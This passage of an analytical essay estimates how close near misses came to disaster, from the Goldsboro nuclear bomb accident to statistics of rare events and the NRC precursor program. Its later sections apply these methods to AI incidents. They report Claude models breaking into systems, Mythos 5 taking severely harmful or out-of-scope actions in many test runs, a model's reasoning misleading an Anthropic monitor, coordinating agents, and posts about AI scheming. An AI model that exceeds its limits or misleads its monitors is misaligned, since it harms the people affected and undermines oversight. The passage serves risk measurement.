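None of these counts measures how close the event came to disaster. Lapp's five failures had one cause. *The final switch* (Wellerstein, 2013) quotes a 1987 Sandia review in which R. N. Brodie explains that the timer, the parachute, the batteries and the firing signal "all followed as a natural consequence" of the bomb's falling free with its generator armed. Several of these devices were designed to detect that the bomb had dropped, so they worked as intended and could not have distinguished an accident from an attack. Only the pins and the arm/safe switch could have stopped the sequence, and the aircraft's break-up had removed the pins.

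Maggelet's higher count has a similar weakness. The crew's steps all served to get the right current to the switch, so a stray current that turned the switch would have bypassed every step.

### How reliable was the last switch?

How close the Goldsboro accident came to disaster depends mainly on how likely a stray current was to turn the switch. Parker Jones thought it "credible" that a mid-air break-up could cause a short circuit to the arming line. Brodie noted that any 28-volt source could turn such a switch, and that the wire leading to it might be tens of feet long. Wellerstein describes an internal Sandia film in which an engineer mentions "some 30-some incidents" of such switches operating by accident.

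A few weeks after Goldsboro, a B-52 crashed in California. Its bombs had an improved switch meant to keep the first battery off, but the battery in one of them started anyway. Investigators suspected that a short circuit had carried current around the switch. This did not arm the bomb, but it makes Parker Jones's concern more plausible.

We can't calculate a failure rate from the 30 incidents without knowing how many switches were in service and for how long. Most of the incidents may also have happened during maintenance or ordinary flight, whereas an aircraft breaking up could make a stray current much more likely, or could cut the wire before any current reached the switch.

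Hansen considered Goldsboro very dangerous, but he also wrote that it was "impossible for the weapon(s) to fire" because nobody had thrown the arming switch and the break-up had not moved it. That is true of the bomb when it hit the ground, but it leaves open how likely the switch was to move while the plane was breaking up, which is what most people want to know when they ask how close the accident came to disaster.

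The second bomb looked more alarming but was further from exploding. Jack ReVelle, an officer who helped dig it out of a muddy field, remembered his sergeant saying that the switch was "on arm". Sandia found that the impact had turned the switch's indicator and broken its electrical contacts. The bomb had also left the plane at a lower altitude, and its parachute never opened. Its timer had run for only 12 to 15 seconds, so the high-voltage battery had not started. The National Security Archive called the bomb "virtually 'armed'" in the subtitle of its 2014 article, but explained in the text that it was not close to detonation.

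Daniel Ellsberg, who said he had seen a classified document on the accident, counted the failures in both bombs together and concluded that every kind of interlock had failed. His conclusion is a reason to distrust each kind of safeguard, but it overstates how close the accident came to disaster, because the failures did not all occur in the same bomb.

### Safeguards, flawed organizations and luck

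In the Sandia film, the safety engineer William Stevens notes that some people could say the first bomb "worked exactly like designed", and others that "all but one switch operated". Both descriptions are accurate, and the argument over what near misses mean is largely about which deserves more weight.

Officials have often treated the absence of a disaster as reassurance. In the mid-1970s, a review of the US stockpile found no way to predict how likely a nuclear detonation was in certain kinds of accident. According to the National Security Archive, senior officials decided that more studies and gradual improvements were acceptable because no accidental detonation had occurred. Harold Brown was similarly confident in "human safeguards" after the false missile warnings of 1979 and 1980.

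A barrier holding in one real emergency is only weak evidence that it is reliable. Suppose a good switch would hold in 99.9 percent of emergencies and a poor one in 90 percent. One success multiplies the odds that the switch is good by only 0.999/0.9, or about 1.1.

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested two theories of accidents against the history of US nuclear forces. Charles Perrow argued that accidents are unavoidable in complex systems whose parts affect one another quickly, even when everything operates as designed. The rival theory is that some organizations have features that make them highly reliable. According to Ladkin's summary, Sagan concluded that the history supports Perrow's theory and that chance prevented an accidental detonation.

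Sagan also argues that organizations resist learning from near misses because the lessons reflect badly on them. The National Security Archive explains his view that officials who blame a computer chip or one person's mistake can go on believing that the system is "foolproof". He cites a 1988 official history in which Strategic Air Command described its alert operation before 1966 as "without incident", a description that leaves out Goldsboro.

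The response to Goldsboro only partly supports Sagan. Officials had approved an improved switch a year before the crash, but neither bomb had it. The organization was slow to fix a known weakness, and it later omitted the accident from its own history. But it acted quickly after the crash. Sandia reported within weeks that the safety pins could not be relied on in such an accident, and the military took similar bombs off alert until they had the improved switch.

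Benoît Pelopidas, a political scientist who co-wrote the Chatham House study, emphasizes luck more. He argues that crediting control for every avoided disaster makes people overconfident, because some disasters were avoided in ways that did not depend on control or after it had failed. Sagan's argument is mostly about why organizations misread their own record, but Pelopidas applies the point to historians and the public as well.

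Almost any outcome depends on some detail nobody controlled, so "luck" is a more useful term if evidence could count against it. A barrier probably worked by design if documents from before the event show that it was meant to stop this kind of failure, tests under similar conditions show that it usually does, and small changes in the circumstances would not have changed the outcome. An escape was lucky if it depended on a coincidence, such as where a wire broke or who happened to be in the room.

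Engineers designed the switch in the first Goldsboro bomb to prevent a detonation unless the crew armed the bomb. It did so, but it may have been luck that the accident didn't test the switch more severely. Ladkin notes that nobody seems to have properly assessed the switch's reliability in an accident of this kind, and the outcome may have depended on which wires touched. McNamara told officials in January 1963 that "literally the failure of two wires to cross" had averted an explosion.

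The second bomb had the same switch on "safe" when it left the plane. Its timer also didn't run down, but only by luck, because the bomb was released late and its parachute failed for unexplained reasons. Counting the unfinished timer as a safeguard that worked would be a mistake, since the next bomb might fall from higher up.

People can be barriers by luck too. Arkhipov, for example, only happened to be aboard B-59.

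### How people judge near misses

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) tested whether people give credit for luck. Students, NASA employees and NASA contractors rated a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. The manager got similar ratings for the near miss and the success, and both differed significantly from the ratings for failure.

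In further experiments, people who knew about near misses tended to choose a riskier option because they felt safer. In one of these experiments, Dillon and Tinsley gave both groups data on failures but gave only one group the final paragraph, which described near misses.

Feeling safer could be reasonable, since a system that survives several close calls may be sturdier than it looked. Dillon and Tinsley considered that explanation, but concluded that people felt less danger without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure.

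The effect seems to depend on how people interpret the event. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people took more risk if they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and were more cautious if they saw it as one that almost happened. Stevens's two descriptions of the Goldsboro bomb differ in much the same way. Expertise may not help much, since Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* reports that both risk professionals and members of the public took fewer precautions after near misses involving floods or hurricanes.

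The same small group of researchers ran all these studies, and the later ones extend the 2008 experiments without repeating them exactly. *Near-losses in insurance markets* (Heinrich, Seifert and Then, 2019) provides a partial check from a separate team. In that experiment, near-losses changed the supply of insurance and the demand for it when people had to anticipate what others would do, but did not change how individuals valued it on their own. The direction of the original effect is therefore fairly well supported within one research program, but the effect may not appear in every setting.

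The working environment may also affect whether people recognize a near miss. Design World describes a study of NASA in which people recognized more near misses when leaders emphasized safety and the project's importance. An organization that wants an honest estimate of how close an event came to disaster should probably ask people who do not know how it ended. They could read the record up to a chosen point and estimate what would happen next.

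### What rerunning an AI model adds

Investigators can resample an AI model from the same point in an incident to estimate how often it would take the harmful action. They can't repeat a bomber's breakup to see how often a wire touches the arming line. If the model takes the harmful action in 10 of 100 reruns, the estimated probability from that point is 10 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 5 to 18 percent. Reruns can also show that a harmless outcome was lucky, as they did when Anthropic reran the model that had stopped its own attack.

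The result depends heavily on where researchers restart the model, because everything already in the transcript influences what it does next. If they restart it just after its reasoning has settled on an action, it will probably take that action, but if they restart it an hour earlier, the action may never come up. Researchers who choose the restart point after seeing the outcome can therefore make the same event look almost certain or very unlikely. They should set a rule in advance, such as restarting at every fiftieth action, and publish the rate for each point.

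A rerun also takes place in a different setting. Researchers can't attack a real website again to see how it would respond, so they have to simulate its replies or stop after the model's first few actions. The further a rerun continues, the less it resembles the original event. Even the first action may differ if the developer has changed the model's tools or settings.

The model may also notice that it is in a test. It might then behave better because it expects to be watched, or worse because it thinks nobody can get hurt, so researchers can't simply adjust the figure in one direction. They can compare reruns in which the model mentions a test with those in which it doesn't, but it may suspect a test without mentioning it.

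Even a perfect rerun measures only the model's branch of the event tree. Suppose a model goes ahead in 60 percent of reruns and a human reviewer misses 20 percent of harmful actions. If the two failures are unrelated, the closeness is 12 percent. But the reasoning that persuaded the model could also persuade the reviewer, as Mythos 5's talk of a simulation misled one of Anthropic's monitors. If the reviewer misses 80 percent of the actions the model has justified this way, the closeness is 48 percent. Researchers can test for this by showing reviewers the rerun transcripts, mixed with harmless ones.

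### A short form for stating closeness

An estimate of how close an event came to disaster should name the harm, the starting point and the barriers that remained, then give a range and the assumptions behind it. The table does this for the first Goldsboro bomb. Its range is a rough judgment, because no published test measured how often an aircraft break-up would turn the switch.

| Item | First Goldsboro bomb |
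|---|---|
| Harm | A nuclear detonation |
| Starting point | The break-up has pulled the pins, but the bomb is still connected to the plane |
| Remaining barrier | The arm/safe switch, which is on "safe" |
| Closeness | Between 0.1% and 10% |
| Assumption behind the low figure | A stray current would rarely reach the right wire for long enough |
| Assumption behind the high figure | Short circuits are common in a break-up, and some would reach the arming line |
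| Assumption behind both | The rest of the firing sequence would work, as it did up to the switch |
| Evidence that would narrow the range | Tests on damaged wiring; records of the 30 or so accidental operations, with the number of switches in service |

The two ends of this range differ by a factor of 100, and an analyst should not replace them with a midpoint. Stevens wrote in a 2001 history that the risks of an unintended detonation "cannot ever be really known", according to the National Security Archive, which published the document. Even so, a wide range rules out some claims. Someone who thinks the bomb almost certainly should have exploded would have to explain why a short to the arming line was likely, not just credible, and someone who calls the danger negligible would have to explain why the same kind of switch had operated by accident.

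## Estimating the risk of disaster from near misses

Knowing how close the Goldsboro bomb came to exploding does not give the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion next year. That also depends on how often bombers break up in flight. The two quantities combine in a simple identity:

disaster rate = near-miss rate × probability that a near miss becomes a disaster

Here "near miss" has to cover every event that reached the chosen starting point, including any that ended in disaster. Suppose the nurses in a hospital start four tenfold overdoses a year, and each overdose has a 1-in-500 chance of killing the patient, as in the earlier example. The expected rate is 4 × 0.002 = 0.008 deaths a year, or one every 125 years.

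More near misses do not always mean more danger. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, add a third factor, the average severity of the harm. They give a hypothetical example of a lender whose AI system fails on 30 of 1,000 loan applications a month. With little human oversight, 85 percent of the failures take effect, which means 25.5 harmful errors and 4.5 near misses. With human reviewers, only 15 percent take effect, which means 4.5 harmful errors and 25.5 near misses, nearly six times as many near misses as with little oversight.

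The identity is easy to misapply. In 2012 a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in 45 minutes. Srivastava and Sah set that loss equal to the product of the probability of failure, 0.9 for how automated the trading was, and an assumed maximum loss of $500 million. They concluded that the software release had a 98 percent chance of failing. But the identity describes an average over many releases, and they applied it to a single release they had chosen because it failed.

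### Estimating rates from few events

Analysts usually start with a Poisson model, which assumes that events occur independently and at a constant rate. If the rate is λ and the exposure is *T*, the probability of *k* events is:

P(*k*) = e^(−λ*T*) × (λ*T*)^*k* / *k*!

The obvious estimate of λ is *k*/*T*, but when *k* is small, one event more or less changes it a lot. A gamma prior with parameters *a* and *b* makes the estimate more stable. It works as if the analyst had already seen *a* events in *b* units of exposure. After the analyst observes *k* events in *T* units, the posterior mean of λ is (*a* + *k*)/(*b* + *T*).

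Three false alarms led to threat assessment conferences in the United States between January 1979 and June 1980, a raw rate of two a year. Suppose an analyst had expected one such alarm every two years and gave that expectation the same weight as two years of data, so *a* = 1 and *b* = 2. The new estimate is (1 + 3)/(2 + 1.5), or about 1.1 a year, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.3 to 2.5. This estimate is probably still too high for the Cold War as a whole, because the two senators investigated that period after its alarms had become notorious.

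The second factor is harder to estimate when no near miss has yet become a disaster. If each of *n* independent near misses has probability *p* of becoming a disaster, the chance that none does is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives a 95 percent upper bound of about 3/*n*. After 300 near misses without a disaster, the bound is 1 percent, though the true probability could be far lower.

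The shortcut is inaccurate for small *n*, and the exact bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), is better. None of the four threat assessment conferences of 1979 and 1980 led to a missile attack conference. With *n* = 4 the bound is 53 percent, so these four good outcomes are very weak evidence that *p* is low. The rule also assumes every near miss has the same *p*, but engineers often repair a barrier after it fails, and one hidden weakness can affect a whole series of events.

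Estimating the risk of disaster also requires a model of how severe incidents are. *Dark Speculation* (2025) treats AI catastrophes as events that arrive at a constant rate, each with a random loss. In the simplest version, losses follow an exponential distribution, which almost rules out very large disasters, since only one event in 22,000 would cause more than ten times the average loss. Under a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1.5, which gives large losses more weight, about one in 164 would. A handful of small incidents could fit either distribution, so they can't show how likely a huge loss is.

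### Correcting for doubtful, missing and outdated data

Counting a doubtful report as one event overstates the rate, and leaving it out understates it. The simplest correction is to add up the reports' probabilities of being true. Ten reports that each have a 30 percent chance of being true count as three events.

To correct for missing reports, analysts divide the count by the reporting rate. If hospitals report a quarter of their near misses, 20 reports imply about 80 events. But few people know the reporting rate for AI. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, an event must pass six stages before it enters a public database: somebody must detect the harm, recognize that AI caused it, record it and report it, and the database must pick up the report and classify it as in scope. If 80 percent of events pass each stage, 26 percent get through all six,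 and 20 reports imply 76 events. If only 70 percent pass each stage, 12 percent get through, and 20 reports imply 170 events. Dramatic failures of consumer products in English-speaking countries get through more easily, so each kind of event needs its own reporting rate.

Dividing by the reporting rate assumes that the hidden events resemble the reported ones. Srivastava and Sah suggest dropping that assumption and using bounds developed by the economist Charles Manski, though they don't work through an example. Suppose 20 of 100 reported AI failures caused harm, and another 100 failures went unreported. The true share of failures that caused harm is 10 percent if none of the hidden ones did, and 60 percent if all of them did. In general, if the harmful share among reported failures is *q* and a fraction *ρ* of failures is unreported, the true share lies between (1 − *ρ*)*q* and (1 − *ρ*)*q*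 + *ρ*. The width of this range is *ρ*, so the bounds rule out very little when most failures go unreported. With 90 percent unreported, the range in this example runs from 2 to 92 percent.

Old data also lose relevance when a system changes. Suppose a developer recorded 4 harmful runs in 1,000 with an old model and none in 300 with its replacement. Pooling all runs gives a rate of 0.31 percent. Using only the new runs gives zero, with an upper bound of 1 percent. A compromise is to count each old run as a fifth of a new one, which makes the gamma prior 0.8 events in 200 runs and the new estimate 0.8/500, or 0.16 percent. The weight of one fifth is a judgment, and it should be smaller if the developer has also changed the model's tools or safeguards.

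### The nuclear accident precursor program

Since 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has used near misses to estimate the risk of disaster. Its *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* describes how staff review operating experience for precursors, events that could have been part of a chain leading to reactor core damage. They rank each precursor by its conditional core damage probability, which is the probability that core damage would follow, given that the event occurred.

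To estimate the probability that an event would have led to core damage, analysts place it on an event tree. They treat the failures that occurred as certain, give the remaining safety systems their usual failure probabilities, and allow for the chance that operators would have fixed the problem. If part of a safety system was broken but nothing else went wrong, they calculate how much this raised the probability of core damage over the time it was broken. The NRC counts such a condition as a precursor if the increase is at least one in a million.

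The program has a natural unit of exposure, the reactor-year, and nearly complete reporting, both of which AI researchers mostly lack. Operators must by law report certain events, and the NRC has its own inspectors at every plant, so Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, calls compliance "virtually absolute". Most reports are minor. Hunter (2024), in *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2023 Annual Report*, counts 138 reports for 2023, of which staff screened out 119 and analyzed 19.

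The first study reviewed about 19,400 reports, found 169 precursors between 1969 and 1979, and used them to estimate 2.3 severe core damage accidents per 1,000 reactor-years, or one in about 435 reactor-years. The estimate for 1980 and 1981 was one in 6,250 reactor-years, about 14 times lower, which Sattison attributes to more reliable systems, added protection and fewer linked failures. The number of precursors found rose from about 15 a year in the first period (169 in eleven years) to 29 a year in the second (58 in two years), although Sattison writes that the number per year stayed about the same. That could still be true per reactor-year if the number of reactors had grown enough.

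A few events dominate such estimates. In 1985, analysts found 63 precursors. The most serious had a conditional probability of at least 1 percent, while the probabilities for 61 of the others would total less than 1 percent even if each were at the top of its range. A mistake about the worst event can therefore matter more than dozens of mistakes about the rest.

*The US NRC's accident sequence precursor program* (Johnson and Rasmuson, 1996) shows that estimating an accident rate by adding up the conditional probabilities and dividing by the exposure overestimates the rate of severe core damage. For example, this can happen with a hypothetical plant that has three layers of cooling. The main pump stops once a year, the backup pump then fails 10 percent of the time, and the last system fails 1 percent of the time. Core damage requires all three failures, so the true rate is 1 × 0.1 × 0.01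 = 0.001 a year.

In a year when the backup works, analysts score the event at 0.001, because the backup and the last system might both have failed. In a year when the backup fails, they score it at 0.01. The average annual score is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0019, almost twice the true rate of 0.001. The average is too high because it counts backup failures twice, once when they happen and again as a possibility in the years when the backup works.

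One remedy is to score every event from the same point, such as when the main pump stops. Johnson and Rasmuson instead propose a Bayesian method that uses successes as well as failures. An AI developer would make the same error by scoring some runs from when the model reached the internet and others from when it attacked something.

Trends in the number of precursors are also unreliable. The program listed 33 precursors above one in a million for 1987 and five for 1997, but the NRC changed its selection rules and plant models between those years. Sattison concludes that reading overall risk trends from the reports would be inappropriate. Trends in AI incident databases deserve even more caution than trends from this program, which had mandatory reporting and known exposure.

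### From near misses to nuclear war

In a 2013 article in the journal *Science & Global Security*, Anthony Barrett, Seth Baum and Kelly Hostetler used a similar method to model a US or Russian nuclear launch in response to a false alarm. Their inputs included the rate of false alarms, the probability of a crisis between the two countries, and the probability that leaders would launch missiles after a false alarm. The last is the most uncertain, because no leader has ever launched missiles in response to one.

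Baum, Robert de Neufville and Barrett published a broader model in 2018, with 14 ways a nuclear war could start and a list of 60 historical incidents that might have led to one. They offered the list as a first step toward calculating a probability. Anyone doing that calculation has to decide how to treat disputed incidents.

Four of the earlier cases show how much that decision matters. In the next table, the harm is the firing or launch of a nuclear weapon, and all values are illustrative.

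| Case | Probability that it happened | Closeness if it did | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-59: an order to prepare the torpedo | 0.8 | 5% | 0.040 |
| Okinawa: an apparently valid launch order | 0.09 | 30% | 0.027 |
| US warnings, 1979–80: three serious false alarms | 1 each | 0.1% each | 0.003 |
| Able Archer: Soviet leaders feared an attack | 0.4 | 0.5% | 0.002 |
| Total | | | 0.072 |

The total averages about 0.33 percent a year over the 22 years from 1962 to 1983. If an analyst treats the Okinawa order as certain, the expected number of events rises only from 4.3 to 5.2, but the risk rises almost fivefold, to 1.6 percent a year. Leaving the case out lowers the risk to 0.2 percent a year. This one case has such a large effect because the details that make it frightening, such as an order that passed every check, are also the ones in dispute.

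The table is not an estimate of the real risk of nuclear war, because it includes only famous cases and its closeness values are guesses. The first two cases also fell on the same weekend, which violates the assumption that events are independent and occur at a constant rate. A model needs a higher rate for crises than for ordinary years, so the probability of a crisis is a sensible input.

A more direct estimate ignores near misses. The world went 64 years without nuclear war between 1962 and 2026, so the rule of three gives an upper bound on the annual risk of 3/64, or about 4.7 percent. This bound assumes that people would have survived a nuclear war to observe it.

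### What survivors can observe

If a disaster kills everyone, nobody is left to record it, so survivors will never find one in their records, whether the risk was high or low. In 2010, Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom named the resulting bias the "anthropic shadow".

The chance of getting through 64 years without a disaster is 53 percent if the annual risk is 1 percent, and 0.12 percent if it is 10 percent. Survival would normally favor the lower risk by a likelihood ratio of about 450. But if only survivors can estimate the risk, and analysts take their own existence as given, the probability of a clean record is 100 percent in both cases. The ratio is then 1, so the clean record is not evidence for either risk over the other.

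The argument is much weaker when a disaster leaves survivors, as a nuclear war probably would. Suppose each war leaves 1 percent of people alive. Across many possible histories, 99 percent of the people alive at the end would look back on a peaceful record if the risk of war was 1 percent a year, compared with 11 percent if it was 10 percent a year. A peaceful record therefore still favors the lower risk, with a likelihood ratio of about 9. If half the population survived each war, the ratio would be about 290.

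Some philosophers reject the argument even for extinction. In an example made famous by John Leslie, a firing squad of fifty marksmen shoots at a prisoner and all miss. The prisoner could not have observed any other result, yet would be right to suspect that they missed on purpose. Similarly, somebody who was alive in 1962 could treat having survived the following decades as evidence that the risk was fairly low. Philosophers still disagree about whether to take one's own existence for granted when weighing the evidence.

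Near misses are useful evidence because survivors can observe them. But the record of near misses is also biased, because the closest calls were the most likely to end in extinction, which leaves survivors with a milder sample. Testing the barriers directly is a safer way to estimate the second factor in the identity.

This bias hardly affects current AI data, because an incident such as a model entering a company's database doesn't kill the people who could report it. Selective reporting and missing denominators are much larger problems.

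### Different rates for the same AI behavior

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that most analysis of catastrophic AI risk is still qualitative and that researchers dispute even the structure of the scenarios. The Claude break-ins are unusual because several denominators are available for calculating their rate, and the results differ widely depending on which is used.

| Events | Exposure | Rate |
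|---|---|---|
| 4 incidents | About 481 million transcripts searched by September | 0.8 per 100 million |
| 4 incidents | 9.2 million of those transcripts, with signs of internet access | 43 per 100 million |
| 3 incidents | 141,006 runs searched in July | 2 per 100,000 |
| 9 runs with out-of-scope actions | 43 runs in which the UK AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 internet access | 21% |
| About 123 runs with severe harmful actions | 150 simulated runs of Mythos 5 in the replicated scenario | 82% |

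The rate fell 2,500-fold between July and September because Anthropic widened its search to include many transcripts from settings where a break-in was unlikely or impossible, not because Claude became that much safer. The July figure is also imprecise, since three events are consistent with a rate anywhere from 0.4 to 6 per 100,000. Counting the six harmful runs instead of the three incidents would double the estimate. A rate per hour might be better still, since the harmful runs each lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours and gave the model more opportunities than a short test would.

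The figures of 2 per 100,000 and 82 percent answer different questions. The first concerns how often a run in a large and mixed collection ended in a break-in. The second concerns how often Mythos 5 did something severely harmful once it was in a scenario designed to have no permitted solution. The two connect through another product:

harm per run = share of runs with dangerous conditions × probability of harm under those conditions

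Mythos 5 produced one of the runs found in July. If it behaves in real exercises as it did in the replication, one harmful run would imply that it had faced such conditions only about 1/0.82 = 1.2 times. The rate would then be low because the conditions were rare, not because the model showed restraint.

If somebody put Mythos 5 into 1,000 scenarios like the replicated one, they would expect 0.02 break-ins based on the July rate and 820 harmful runs based on the replication. The July rate is clearly the wrong one to use here, but the replication's 82 percent comes from a simulation and is probably too high for real systems. The institute measured 21 percent on the real internet, though with different tasks and a broader definition of harm. Neither the July rate nor the 82 percent applies to ordinary use, where nobody asks the model to hack anything.

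The mix of tasks can change a rate just as much. Bouke uses figures from OpenAI's report on ExploitGym, which has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as any other task, (0.93/198)/(0.07/700). A developer that removed impossible tasks from a test could greatly reduce the rate of such behavior without changing the model.

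### Competing ways for a run to end

A single percentage per run also hides how long the run was and whether the model could quit. Bouke treats a run as a series of steps that can end in three ways: the model completes the task, stops safely or breaks its limits. If the probabilities per step are *s*, *g* and *e*, and *h* is their sum, the probability that a run breaks its limits within *K* steps is:

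F(*K*) = (*e*/*h*) × [1 − (1 − *h*)^*K*]

If a task is impossible, *s* is zero. A model that cannot stop and has a 1 percent chance per step of breaking its limits then has a 63 percent chance of breaking them within 100 steps. If it instead has a 4 percent chance per step of stopping, the figure falls to 20 percent. If it cannot stop but safeguards block half of its attempts to break its limits, the figure falls only to 39 percent.

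The formula assumes these probabilities stay constant. They probably didn't in the Claude cases, where the models became harder to stop as their own activity accumulated. Bouke also gives a version for changing probabilities, but it requires records of each step. None of the 102 evaluations in Bouke's audit provided everything the full method needs, and 79 did not distinguish running out of steps from failing the task.

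A small risk per agent can become a large risk across a group. If each of 700 agents independently has a 0.1 percent chance of breaking its limits, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999^700, or about 50 percent. If the agents are not independent, that chance could be anywhere from 0.1 to 70 percent. The agents that attacked Hugging Face exchanged messages, so their failures were almost certainly not independent. Sharing a discovery could also raise every agent's chance of breaking its limits, and then even 70 percent would be too low.

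### Borrowing methods from public health

Epidemiologists often work with late and incomplete case counts from a population of uncertain size. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapts their methods to AI. The paper corrects for late reports, divides the counts by a measure of exposure and adjusts for media attention. It then places each type of incident in one of six phases, which run from no known cases through rapid growth to rare and under control.

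Abraham and colleagues checked the approach on self-driving cars in California, where companies must report collisions within ten days and disclose their test mileage every year. They compared the officially reported collisions with incidents in the AI Incident Database, which mostly come from news reports. From January 2019 to February 2025, the monthly counts had a correlation of only 0.12, and allowing for delays of up to six months did not produce a significant match. When they assigned phases to each series separately, the phases matched in 15 percent of months, compared with about 10 percent expected by chance.

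The mileage data also changed the apparent trend. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the raw number of incidents was flat, while the number per million miles fell. Abraham and colleagues say this suggests that the incident numbers reflect more driving rather than greater danger. But the fall was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.274). If the true rate had been constant, a trend at least this strong would have appeared by chance about 27 percent of the time.

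Deepfakes have no equivalent of mileage, so the researchers used the number of stars that users had given to eight deepfake programs on GitHub, a site for sharing software, and halved each star's weight every two years. The adjusted series moved to a higher level in March 2022, about a year before the raw counts surged. The result held when they changed the half-life and other settings. That doesn't show that stars track use, because a popular website could let millions of people make deepfakes without adding any stars.

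Because the statistics alone did poorly on self-driving cars, Abraham and colleagues want panels of experts to decide the phase. They tried this themselves by reading the news-based reports and identifying when companies began or stopped operating in California. Their reading matched two of the main shifts in the official data. But they had already analyzed the official data in the same paper, so a panel that had not seen that data would be a fairer test.

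### What a rising count can mean

Some of the newest AI incident counts come from users' public posts. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London research organization, looked for cases in which an AI system acted against its user's intentions or hid what it was doing. They collected about 3.4 million posts from X, used language models to filter and score them, and counted 698 separate incidents between October 2025 and March 2026.

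The monthly count rose from 65 to 319, an increase of 4.9 times. Posts about such behavior rose 1.7 times and negative posts about AI 1.3 times, so general interest in the subject probably doesn't explain the whole increase. But these comparisons do not measure how much people used AI agents. The count is a product of several quantities:

count = uses × incidents per use × share that users post × share that the scoring accepts

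If the use of agents tripled and users became 1.7 times as likely to post good evidence, the count would be 5.1 times as high even if the number of incidents per use stayed the same. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that greater use or better reporting could explain the rise. The rise therefore doesn't show that the models have become less reliable, but it matters even if they haven't, because more use still means more total harm.

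The count also depends on the scoring, because 516 of the 698 incidents received a five out of nine, the lowest score that counted. A slightly stricter grader could have removed most of the incidents, and slightly clearer screenshots could have added many more. Claude Opus 4.6 did the scoring and agreed well with human reviewers, but on a test set of only 52 posts.

Most of the incidents did limited or reversible damage, although in one case a coding agent deleted a system that held two and a half years of student work. No incident received the top score. The count therefore helps estimate the first factor in the identity but is of little use for estimating the second, the probability that such behavior becomes a disaster.

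Later figures come from the centre's Loss of Control Observatory, which also relies on posts on X. The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) reported more than 300 cases for July, almost twice as many as in June, and called this a record pace. But the earlier study had found 319 in the month to March 12. If the counting rules stayed the same, monthly cases fell by about half by June and then recovered, which looks more like fluctuation than steady growth. Eastern Eye (2026) put the total for the year at more than 1,600. Software developers posted most of these cases, so failures that affect people who don't write code or use X are probably missing.

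Other collections have different biases. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) identifies two opposing biases in the AI Incident Database. Public interest in AI increases reporting, but journalists may ignore failures that have become routine. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) warns that its counts reflect who publishes, and it gives a malware campaign one entry however many victims it has. The OECD found that AI incidents were getting more media attention while falling as a share of all AI news. Neither trend measures risk per use, since the share could have fallen because journalists wrote more about AI products and investment.
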